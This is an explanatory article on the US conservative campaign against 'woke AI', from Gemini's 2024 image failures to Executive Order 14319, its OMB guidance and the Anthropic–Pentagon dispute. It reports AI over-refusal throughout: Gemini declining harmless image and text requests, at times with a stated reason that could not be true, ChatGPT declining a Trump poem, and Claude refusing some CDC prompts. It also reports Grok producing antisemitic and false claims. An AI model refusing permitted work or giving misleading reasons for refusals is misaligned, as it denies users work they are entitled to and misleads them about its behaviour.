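# The US conservative campaign against "woke AI" refusals, from Gemini to Trump's executive order

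## Google's Gemini image failure of February 2024

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, conservatives in the United States have argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which write text and make pictures on request, refuse certain requests or slant their responses for political reasons. They call this "woke AI". In July 2025 President Donald Trump turned the complaint into federal purchasing policy with Executive Order 14319, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. The campaign grew quickly after a failure at Google in February 2024, and some of the examples in the order come from that failure.

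Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, according to Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reports that the chatbot became Gemini on 8 February. Users typed a description, and a separate model, Imagen 2, drew the picture.

By 21 February, users of the social network X were sharing pictures that Gemini had got badly wrong. One widely shared post, described by The Washington Post (2024), appeared to show Gemini answering a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" with a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Other posts showed a woman as pope and, as NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024)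 reported, a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. Elon Musk, who owns X, spread the posts further, and the New York Post put one of the images on its front page. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

### Two separate faults

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He described two faults, and distinguishing between them makes most of the later argument easier to understand.

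The request for a Founding Father shows how the first problem arose. Google had tuned the feature to show people of several ethnicities in response to an open request, such as one for someone walking a dog, because its users live all over the world. The Founding Father request also named no race, so the tuning applied to it, even though what those men looked like is a matter of historical record. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

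The other fault produced refusals. When a user names a race, the tuning has nothing to fill in, and Raghavan agreed that Gemini should draw what the user asks for (the example in his post was "a white veterinarian with a dog"). Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reproduced a different result from one X user. Asked for a white family, Gemini replied that it was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race", but asked for a Black family, it drew a young man and woman meditating in a living room. The reason Gemini gave can't have been the real one, because such a rule would have blocked both pictures. Raghavan said the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and was treating harmless prompts as sensitive.

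That explains refusals in general, but not why they fell so heavily on one group. When Fox reporters asked for a picture of a Black person, Gemini also refused, but it offered to show pictures celebrating Black achievement instead. When they asked for the same celebration of white people, Gemini was "hesitant" and said the media had long favored them. It did not object to the request for Native Americans or Asians. This unequal treatment was the critics' best evidence. Raghavan responded only that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

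Gemini could still draw white people. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six everyday prompts that didn't mention race, including requests for a teacher, an engineer and a handsome man, and white people appeared in the results. Nearly all the refusals that Fox collected came after the user had named the group as "white", "Caucasian" or "European". A learned tendency to refuse prompts containing certain words would explain this pattern better than a ban on white faces would, though a handful of prompts is too few to be sure.

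### What outsiders inferred about hidden rewriting

Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", but many people at the time believed that Gemini was secretly editing users' requests. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two guesses. One was that Gemini changed a request such as "portrait of a chef" to "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous" before it reached the image model. The other was that Google generated more pictures than it displayed and put those with darker skin first.

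The newsletter Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* stated the rewriting as fact. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* was more careful, describing a probable diversity instruction that Google had not confirmed. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, relied partly on Andrew Torba, who runs a competing AI platform, and partly on Gemini itself, which had told a user that it added words like "diverse" to a request for a leprechaun. Neither is a strong source. A chatbot asked how it works will give a plausible answer whether or not it has access to the truth.

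Better evidence comes from a rival product, OpenAI's image tool DALL-E. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change "at the system level" so that DALL-E would show a wider range of people. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested a later version and could read the expanded prompts. When they typed "a group of rich people", a language model expanded it into a description that began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". When they typed just "rich people", the word "diverse" did not appear, and the pictures mostly lacked diversity. Rewriting prompts to add diversity was therefore an existing but crude technique. Google very likely did something similar, but this is an inference from how Gemini behaved.

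### How an assistant comes to refuse

A refusal, in which an assistant declines all or part of a request, can have several causes, including the model's training. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, people grade its answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward answers that score well. If the graders mark down insults and incendiary material, the model learns to avoid them, but it may also learn to avoid topics that often appeared alongside the insults.

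Something similar probably caused a complaint from early 2023, the forerunner of the Gemini affair. ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but wrote one about Joe Biden's. A tweet showing both responses drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reproduced the refusal, as did Brookings' *The politics of AI* in mid-April 2023. When Brookings tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem. People at OpenAI told Semafor that nobody had trained the model or written a rule to avoid Trump. Semafor suggested that so much online text about Trump is vitriolic that the model had confused the subject with the vitriol. The same could have happened at Google with the phrase "white people", though Raghavan did not say so.

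A refusal can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's message. If the operator adds a line telling the model not to discuss candidates, it takes effect at once, with no retraining. Separate programs called filters can also check the request or the finished answer and block it, regardless of what the model would have done. Google said at the launch that it was applying filters to prevent pictures of named people. Platformer reported that ChatGPT had once made a picture of a teddy bear and then refused to show it, which looks like a filter misfiring.

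All of these look the same to the user, who gets a polite refusal instead of a picture or poem. The refusal's wording doesn't reliably show whether a rule, a filter or an unintended effect of training caused it.

The political dispute runs together four things that need separate names:

- An *over-refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request, usually because the model or a filter mistakes it for a sensitive one. The teddy bear is a clear case.
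- A *political refusal* is a refusal to engage with a political request, or with one side's version of it, without a good reason. The Trump poem qualifies, whatever its cause.
- A *safety refusal* is meant to prevent serious harm, for example by withholding help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network.
- A *use restriction* is a limit that the company selling a model sets on what a customer may do with it, such as a contract clause against using it for mass surveillance. The model itself may never refuse anything.

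A single refusal can fit more than one of these terms. By Google's account, Gemini's refusal to depict a white family was an over-refusal, while critics considered it a political refusal. Both could be right, because "over-refusal" describes a mistake and "political refusal" describes a result.

### Anti-white bias or a clumsy correction

Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, quoted one user who called Gemini "Google's DEI-powered AI tool" and reported that Musk had called it "woke" and "racist". "Woke" began in Black American speech as a word for being alert to racial injustice. Conservatives now use it as a term of abuse for progressive views on race, sex and gender, especially when they think an institution is pressing those views on the public. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, the usual name for programs meant to widen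 representation of minorities and women and treat them fairly. Its opponents use the term to mean favoring those groups at the expense of merit or, in this case, accuracy.

For many conservatives, the pictures confirmed what they already believed about Google. The Federalist (2024) cited them alongside a study which found that Gmail had marked as spam up to 77 percent of Republican candidates' emails and less than 10 percent of Democrats'. Those figures concern a different product, and they help explain conservatives' distrust of Google more than they explain what went wrong inside Gemini.

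Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, made a more careful argument about Google's culture. It had first attributed the images to a fear of bad press, but after seeing Gemini's text answers it concluded that Google had come to feel obliged to tell users what to believe. It proposed removing the employees responsible, up to and including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The newsletter also quoted the pollster Nate Silver, who wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". Silver pointed out that Vikings and hockey players are ordinary things to ask for, and questioned how nobody had noticed the problem before the launch.

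Those who saw Gemini's failure as a clumsy correction pointed to the stereotypes that image models produce without correction. The Washington Post had found that one popular model, asked for a person receiving social services, drew only non-white people, although 63 percent of food stamp recipients in the United States were white. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E for "a successful person" twenty times and got twenty young white men in business clothes. Google had good reason to correct for this. Its mistake, as Mitchell argued in Time, was to apply one correction everywhere without considering the foreseeable uses of the tool, including historical scenes. Google had fired Mitchell, so she was not a neutral party, but nor was she a friend defending the company. Mobile World Live reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also called the feature "well-intended"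 but applied "too bluntly".

A clumsy correction explains more of the evidence than a deliberate attempt to exclude white people. Nobody produced an instruction to exclude them, and a company with that aim would hardly have let them appear whenever a user asked for an engineer or a teacher. But Silver's question is still a fair one. Google meant to diversify its pictures, and its testers either never asked for a Viking or saw the result and let it through. Neither would prove hostility to white people, but both suggest that the testers were checking for too little diversity and not for diversity that made a picture inaccurate.

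### The text answers and Google's repair

After Google disabled Gemini's image generation, critics turned to its written answers. When Silver asked whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini replied that it was "not possible to say". BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* reproduced that reply and cited another that treated misgendering someone as worse than nuclear annihilation. Stratechery's list included refusals to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels and help sell a goldfish.

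The goldfish answer is an over-refusal with no obvious party politics in it, while in the Hitler answer Gemini replied but refused to judge. People picked these screenshots because they were outrageous, and Gemini's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the screenshots can't show how often it went wrong. Still, Silver reported getting the Hitler answer after seeing someone else's, and the two faults Raghavan described concerned pictures and did not cover these answers.

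In a memo to staff on 27 February, printed in full in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024), Pichai wrote that both text and image responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and that "we got it wrong". The memo promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Fortune (2024) took this as an admission of favoritism toward ethnic minorities, but Pichai did not say whom the bias favored. Google's co-founder, Sergey Brin, was blunter soon afterwards. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that the company did not know why the model "leans left in many cases", that nobody had intended it, and that rival models would show the same thing under close testing.

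Hassabis had expected pictures of people to return within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024), but Google didn't begin restoring them until late August 2024, six months later. They were made with a new image model, Imagen 3, and were available only to paying subscribers and at first only in English. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the tool still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had improved its evaluations and its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave, but the announcement gave no figures for how often the new version still got a picture wrong or refused a harmless request.

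## Republican criticism and the executive order of July 2025

Gemini's pictures gave people who already distrusted AI companies an example to cite. Eight months before Google's failure, Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) had reported on a 7,000-word manifesto by Andreessen, a venture capitalist. In *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist*, O'Brien and Swenson (2025) describe how "Black George Washington" then became a cautionary example of political bias for Andreessen, Elon Musk, JD Vance and Republican lawmakers. David Sacks, an investor who later became Trump's chief AI adviser, said in 2024 that diversity programming had left the AI "incapable of giving you accurate answers".

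Musk was more worried about Gemini's reach. Gemini had told a user not to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Musk responded on 25 February 2024 that Gemini would be "at the heart of every Google product and YouTube", The Daily Dot reported. Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* quoted his call for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking". The first principle in Trump's order is also called "Truth-seeking".

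Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, responded within days. In early March 2024, he wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and demanded its communications with the federal government. According to Mediaite, Jordan wanted to know what part the government had played in developing "woke Gemini AI". Musk had blamed Google's staff, but Jordan suspected the Biden administration of working through them.

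Delegates adopted the Republican platform on 15 July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform included the complaint, promising to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. It also promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank does not mention chatbots or refusals. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plank an unsurprising backlash and objected to making AI law "by executive decree", according to the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

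Andreessen endorsed Trump that summer and gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting the campaign, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 13 March, Jordan sent a second, much wider round of letters. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* names 16 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The House Judiciary Committee lists these as letters, though some press reports called them subpoenas. The committee had separately subpoenaed Alphabet a week earlier over an alleged "Censorship Campaign" with the Biden administration.

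### Missouri's complaint about answers

Jordan wanted to know whether officials had pushed companies to suppress speech, while Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, targeted the companies over what their chatbots had said.

On 23 June 2025, the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents, "specifically in regards to antisemitism". Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer. On 9 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*), Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey wrote to the four companies named in that title and complained about responses to the same prompt.

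*Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, published by the Missouri Attorney General, argues that a company may be deceiving customers, in breach of the state's consumer-protection law, if it advertises its chatbot as neutral but has trained it to distort history. Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies select, curate or censor inputs. He also raised the possible loss of a federal "safe harbor", which legally protects platforms that merely host what other people write.

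The theory is sound in principle, since a company that sells a product as neutral and secretly tilts it has misled its buyers. But the ranking is poor evidence of secret tilting. Any answer to the prompt, which Bailey called a "straightforward historical question", depends on how much weight to give an embassy move, a remark after a riot or a count of antisemitic incidents. MRC Free Speech America had good grounds for mocking Meta AI, which marked Trump down partly for going too far in punishing Harvard over antisemitism, but chatbots often give bad answers that nobody planned. Bailey also listed Copilot among the chatbots that had given "deeply misleading answers", although it had refused to answer in the group's test.

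Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* called Bailey's complaint "logically opposite" to Jordan's, because Jordan accused the companies of censoring too much and Bailey in effect wanted them to censor more. Both men assumed that somebody inside the companies had chosen the slant, but a company could hardly satisfy both by changing how often its model refuses. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the group The Future of Free Speech, pointed out that Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration for "jawboning", or using informal threats to get private companies to suppress speech. They thought Bailey was now trying to do the same.

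### The conservative case

The argument is stronger than the word "woke" makes it sound, and it starts with the concentration of AI in a few companies. A reader who dislikes a newspaper can buy another, but an assistant built into search, email and office software gives one answer, and most people never see what a rival would have written. Andreessen predicted that AI would become "the control layer for everything", including schools, health care and government, UnHerd (2024) reported. He also said Biden officials had told him AI would be a game of "2 or 3 big companies" working closely with the government, according to Hot Air (2024). That is his account of private meetings, but the concern about a handful of firms setting the defaults for everyone doesn't depend on it.

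Refusals make the worry sharper because they can present a viewpoint as caution. The best evidence is in Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence*, which reported how four chatbots answered the same requests for different races. Gemini declined to draw a white family, saying such pictures could serve "harmful purposes" such as stereotypes or deepfakes, but drew Black, Asian and Hispanic families, to which the concern about deepfakes applied equally. Meta AI would not name significant white people in American history, saying whiteness was "a social construct", yet it gave names for every other group. When a chatbot calls a request harmful, it puts the user in the wrong and leaves its opinion unstated, which makes the opinion harder to argue with. Sacks prefers the term "Orwellian AI" for this reason. He told a podcast, The Western Journal reported, that "woke AI" trivializes systems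 that distort answers to suit the people in power.

Andreessen went further and said the slant was "100% intentional", arguing that people at these companies write the policies and build them into the systems. Companies do write such policies, but The Daily Dot found that Grok, which Musk promoted as the anti-woke alternative, gave a user nearly the same answer about Caitlyn Jenner, and it is hard to believe that anyone at xAI had asked for that. Models trained on much the same text can develop the same tendencies. The conservative case doesn't depend on intent, because an unintended slant still reaches millions of people, but intent matters a good deal under the executive order.

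The last step in the argument, and the one Trump's order rests on, is that the government shouldn't spend taxpayers' money on slanted chatbots, even if private companies may build whatever they like. The order's opening section says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market, and claims only a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

### What Executive Order 14319 requires

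Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, at an event that Sacks's podcast helped host. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reports that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, designed the order. The Federal Register published the full text as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

**The examples.** The preamble gives three, without naming any company:

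- A model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. That was an inaccurate response, and the model did not refuse anything.
- A model declined to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. This is the only refusal of the three. It fits Gemini, and it also fits Copilot, which in Fox's test called the request for white people "too vague" and filled it for the rest.
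- A model said a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. This was an answer, and an unqualified "no" was only part of it. Gemini went on to call the question complex, with "no easy answer".

Two of the order's three examples are about pictures, but the order covers large language models, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Google's pictures came from a separate image model. The order leaves it to later guidance whether agencies should apply the principles to anything other than language models, so it may only partly cover Google's pictures, the most famous example of woke AI and the one that inspired the order.

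The executive order allows agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses" to promote "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs.

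The order's ban on encoded judgments does not apply where the judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". If an official asks for the best arguments in favor of a diversity program, the model may write them. A developer may also build in an ideological judgment so long as users can easily find out about it, which makes the order more permissive than its title suggests.

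A later clause confirms this reading. It directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, the office should not require them to disclose model weights, the closely guarded numbers that a model learns in training. The office had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance that took account of technical limits and avoided "over-prescription".

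Each new contract for a language model must require compliance with the order's principles, and agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the decommissioning costs, which the order neither defines nor caps. Removing a model from software that thousands of officials use could be expensive, so a cautious vendor has reason to avoid anything that might count as a violation.

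The order directs the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, which are broadly the government's intelligence, military command and weapons systems, but it does not itself exempt them. This mattered immediately to the largest companies because the Pentagon had just announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The order gives members of the public no right to sue. The agency and its vendor settle between themselves whether a model is neutral enough.

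### Which refusals the principles could reach

Neither principle mentions refusals. A refusal contains no false statement, so the truth-seeking principle covers refusals only on a strained reading. The most likely candidate is a refusal like Meta AI's, where the user asked for simple historical facts that the model clearly had. An agency could argue that a model that withholds such facts for one race does not prioritize historical accuracy. The principle does not cover the 2023 refusal to write a poem praising Trump, because a poem is neither information nor analysis.

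The neutrality requirement covers the poem much better, since a tool that writes one for Biden and not for Trump, as ChatGPT did, isn't nonpartisan. But the order bans encoded judgments only if they are intentional, and OpenAI's staff said that nobody had told the model to avoid Trump. An agency would have to rely on the broader requirement that models be neutral tools, and then decide whether an accident of training counts as "manipulating" a response. If OpenAI had written and published a rule against such poems about Trump, the user exception might even protect that rule.

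A refusal that treats both sides alike easily meets the order's neutrality requirement. Copilot's refusal to rank any president was nonpartisan, but it didn't help users who wanted a ranking. Because the order doesn't reward answering, a vendor worried about decommissioning costs could reasonably conclude that declining all political questions is the safest way to stay neutral. Users would then get more refusals.

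The order also doesn't cover silly over-refusals. Benzinga reported that Gemini refused to draw Abraham Lincoln riding a jet ski and gave no specific reason, which is annoying but favors no ideology. Most safety refusals aren't covered either. A question about making a nerve agent does seek factual information, and the order contains no safety exception, but an open refusal gives the user no false information. Such a refusal would conflict with the order only if an agency thought the developer's idea of harm was itself ideological, as Gemini's explanation about stereotypes arguably was. Neither principle applies to use restrictions, because they are terms of sale and not outputs of a model.

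### Whether neutrality can be defined

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ends, Axios reported. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) makes a similar argument and cites the conservative Justice Antonin Scalia on how vague laws invite arbitrary power. Brookings also warned that small developers can't absorb the legal risk as Google or Microsoft can. It pointed to Bailey's letters as a sign of what officials might count as bias.

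Defenders can reply that the order requires less than its critics assume. It tells the budget office to give vendors latitude, lets vendors disclose judgments instead of removing them, and gives them time to fix a breach. A news report reprinted in Jewish World Review cited analysts who considered the order less heavy-handed than they had feared, and introduced Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute in that context.

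This reply works for disclosure, since an agency can check whether a vendor has published its system prompt. It works less well for the requirement that models be "neutral", which comes with no test for compliance. Governments do buy things under loose standards such as "reasonable" or "fit for purpose", but courts and trades have spent generations working out what those words mean, and nobody has done the same for political neutrality in chatbots.

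### Why only DEI is named

DEI is the only ideology the order names, and Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". The preamble defines DEI broadly enough to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology expected the administration to treat any information about transgender care as woke, and called that "inherently a point of view". The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) concludes that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology.

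The AI Action Plan, which the White House released on the same day, made the suspicion worse. It directs the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. In Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025), a former official said this is hard to reconcile with a principle that puts scientific inquiry first.

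The reply based on the order's text is a good one. "Such as" introduces an example, and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" is not limited to one party. A future Democratic administration could use the same words against a model with a conservative slant. The order defines DEI in its preamble, not in its binding principles. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) likewise promises "reliable, objective information" for Americans in general.

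The order's text is more neutral than the campaign that produced it, but how much that helps depends on the people who enforce it, and they will know what its drafters had in mind. The early signs weren't even-handed. In July 2025, xAI had to remove posts in which Grok praised Hitler. Bailey, whose stated concern was antisemitism, sent xAI no letter, and the order's list of examples includes nothing like Grok's posts.

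### Buying power and the First Amendment

The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing speech because of its viewpoint and limits indirect pressure to do so. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of pressuring insurers to drop it because of its politics. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, applied the case to Missouri, telling Platformer that Bailey may enforce consumer law but may not use the threat of it to change how private companies' products "speak about or rank President Trump".

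The executive order has a stronger legal basis than Bailey's letters, because the government is acting as a customer. An agency that buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits can insist on accurate and impartial answers, much as it can tell a contractor what to print in a leaflet. Even Jain accepted that the administration has some latitude here, as long as its restrictions on speech relate to its purpose in buying the product. But as the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out, the Supreme Court has held that the government can't use its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract.

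Whether the order crosses that limit depends on how companies build their products. A vendor could sell agencies a version with a separate system prompt and leave the public version unchanged, in which case the government would shape only what it pays for. But the order covers how a model is "developed", and training a separate model for federal customers costs far more than writing a separate prompt. If a company retrains its main model to keep its contracts, the government's preferences will also shape the model everyone else uses. That result would be hard to challenge in court because no official would have ordered it.

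Critics expected this kind of self-censorship, according to MarketBeat. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among the companies best placed to object, said little except that they were waiting for detailed guidance. A comment about Missouri that Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, made to Platformer earlier that month probably explains their reasoning: "the formal rule doesn't matter if the political incentives are to try to appease".

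## How the order became contract terms, December 2025 to October 2026

The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Its director, Russell Vought, signed memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies how to turn the order's two principles into contract terms. The memo repeats both principles almost word for word but omits "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle.

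### What vendors must disclose

The memo relies on paperwork. It sets no score that a model has to reach, and it doesn't tell vendors to refuse less often. An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
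- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox

The first of these is largely a list of use restrictions, which means the administration assumed in its own December 2025 guidance that vendors would have some.

An agency that needs more reassurance, for example about a public chatbot, can ask for more information. It may request the system prompt, especially any instructions for questions on which reliable information is missing or contradictory. It may also ask what kinds of output the vendor's filters block, what the vendor changed to satisfy a foreign government, and how the model did on the vendor's own bias tests. The memo gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. A tester might request a poem praising Trump, then one praising Biden, and compare the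 results. This would have caught ChatGPT's lopsided poems in 2023. By comparing the paired results with the list of blocked outputs, an agency could see whether a model refuses one side's requests more often.

The guidance also partly settles whether the principles apply to images, since agencies buying image or voice tools should follow it "where practicable". National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them.

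The memo tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor won't lose its contract over a single slanted answer. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter about the memo in May. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

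### Self-assessment and the case of Grok

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) that vendors choose the bias tests, run them and report the scores themselves. An earlier budget office memo required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. M-26-04 also sets no minimum level of detail for model cards, and Hickok found that the card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

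Hickok also complained that users' reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. That complaint is only partly right, because M-26-04 also tells agencies to set up their own process for staff to report violations. The criticism of the tests is stronger, because a company can tune its model to do well on a known set of paired prompts, and an agency that sees only the company's results can't tell whether the model has improved on anything else.

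Existing contracts may also lack the new terms. Agencies need to add them only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they extend a contract. xAI signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency, so federal offices could keep using Grok without the new terms until March 2027.

Grok was also the clearest test of whether anyone would enforce the principles. A coalition that included Hickok's group warned the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing the model's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By late March 2026, Hickok wrote, the administration had imposed none and was expanding its use of Grok. Hickok was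 a party to the complaint, but the examples are at least as serious as any in the order's preamble.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and a wider meaning of "woke"

The harshest penalty for any AI vendor in this period followed a dispute about use restrictions, not slanted answers. The dispute began with a Pentagon strategy memo that addressed both subjects.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the strategy on 9 January 2026. One section, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", bars AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", as Defense One (2026) reported. The strategy also addresses what users may do with a model, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

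Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon since the previous fall about restrictions on the use of its Claude models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction before Claude went onto its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

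Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the military used Claude. The court record does mention actual refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought anyone had acted maliciously.

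On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

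Trump was now applying the word "woke" to a company that wouldn't sign a contract, two years after the standard example of woke AI was a chatbot that wouldn't draw a white family. Conservatives had long objected to a few technology firms imposing their values on everyone who depends on their products, and that objection also applies when a military depends on Claude. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the case without the insult. It argues that officials accountable to voters should decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor able to put conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

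But the earlier complaint was persuasive largely because users couldn't see the slant or negotiate over it. Anthropic's restrictions were in the contract, where the Pentagon could read them and choose another vendor. Hegseth said at the February meeting that he had many others to choose from. The restrictions favored neither political party, and Executive Order 14319 doesn't cover terms of sale. Hegseth relied on two supply-chain laws instead.

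### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and pointed to behavior that didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". She struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

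The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

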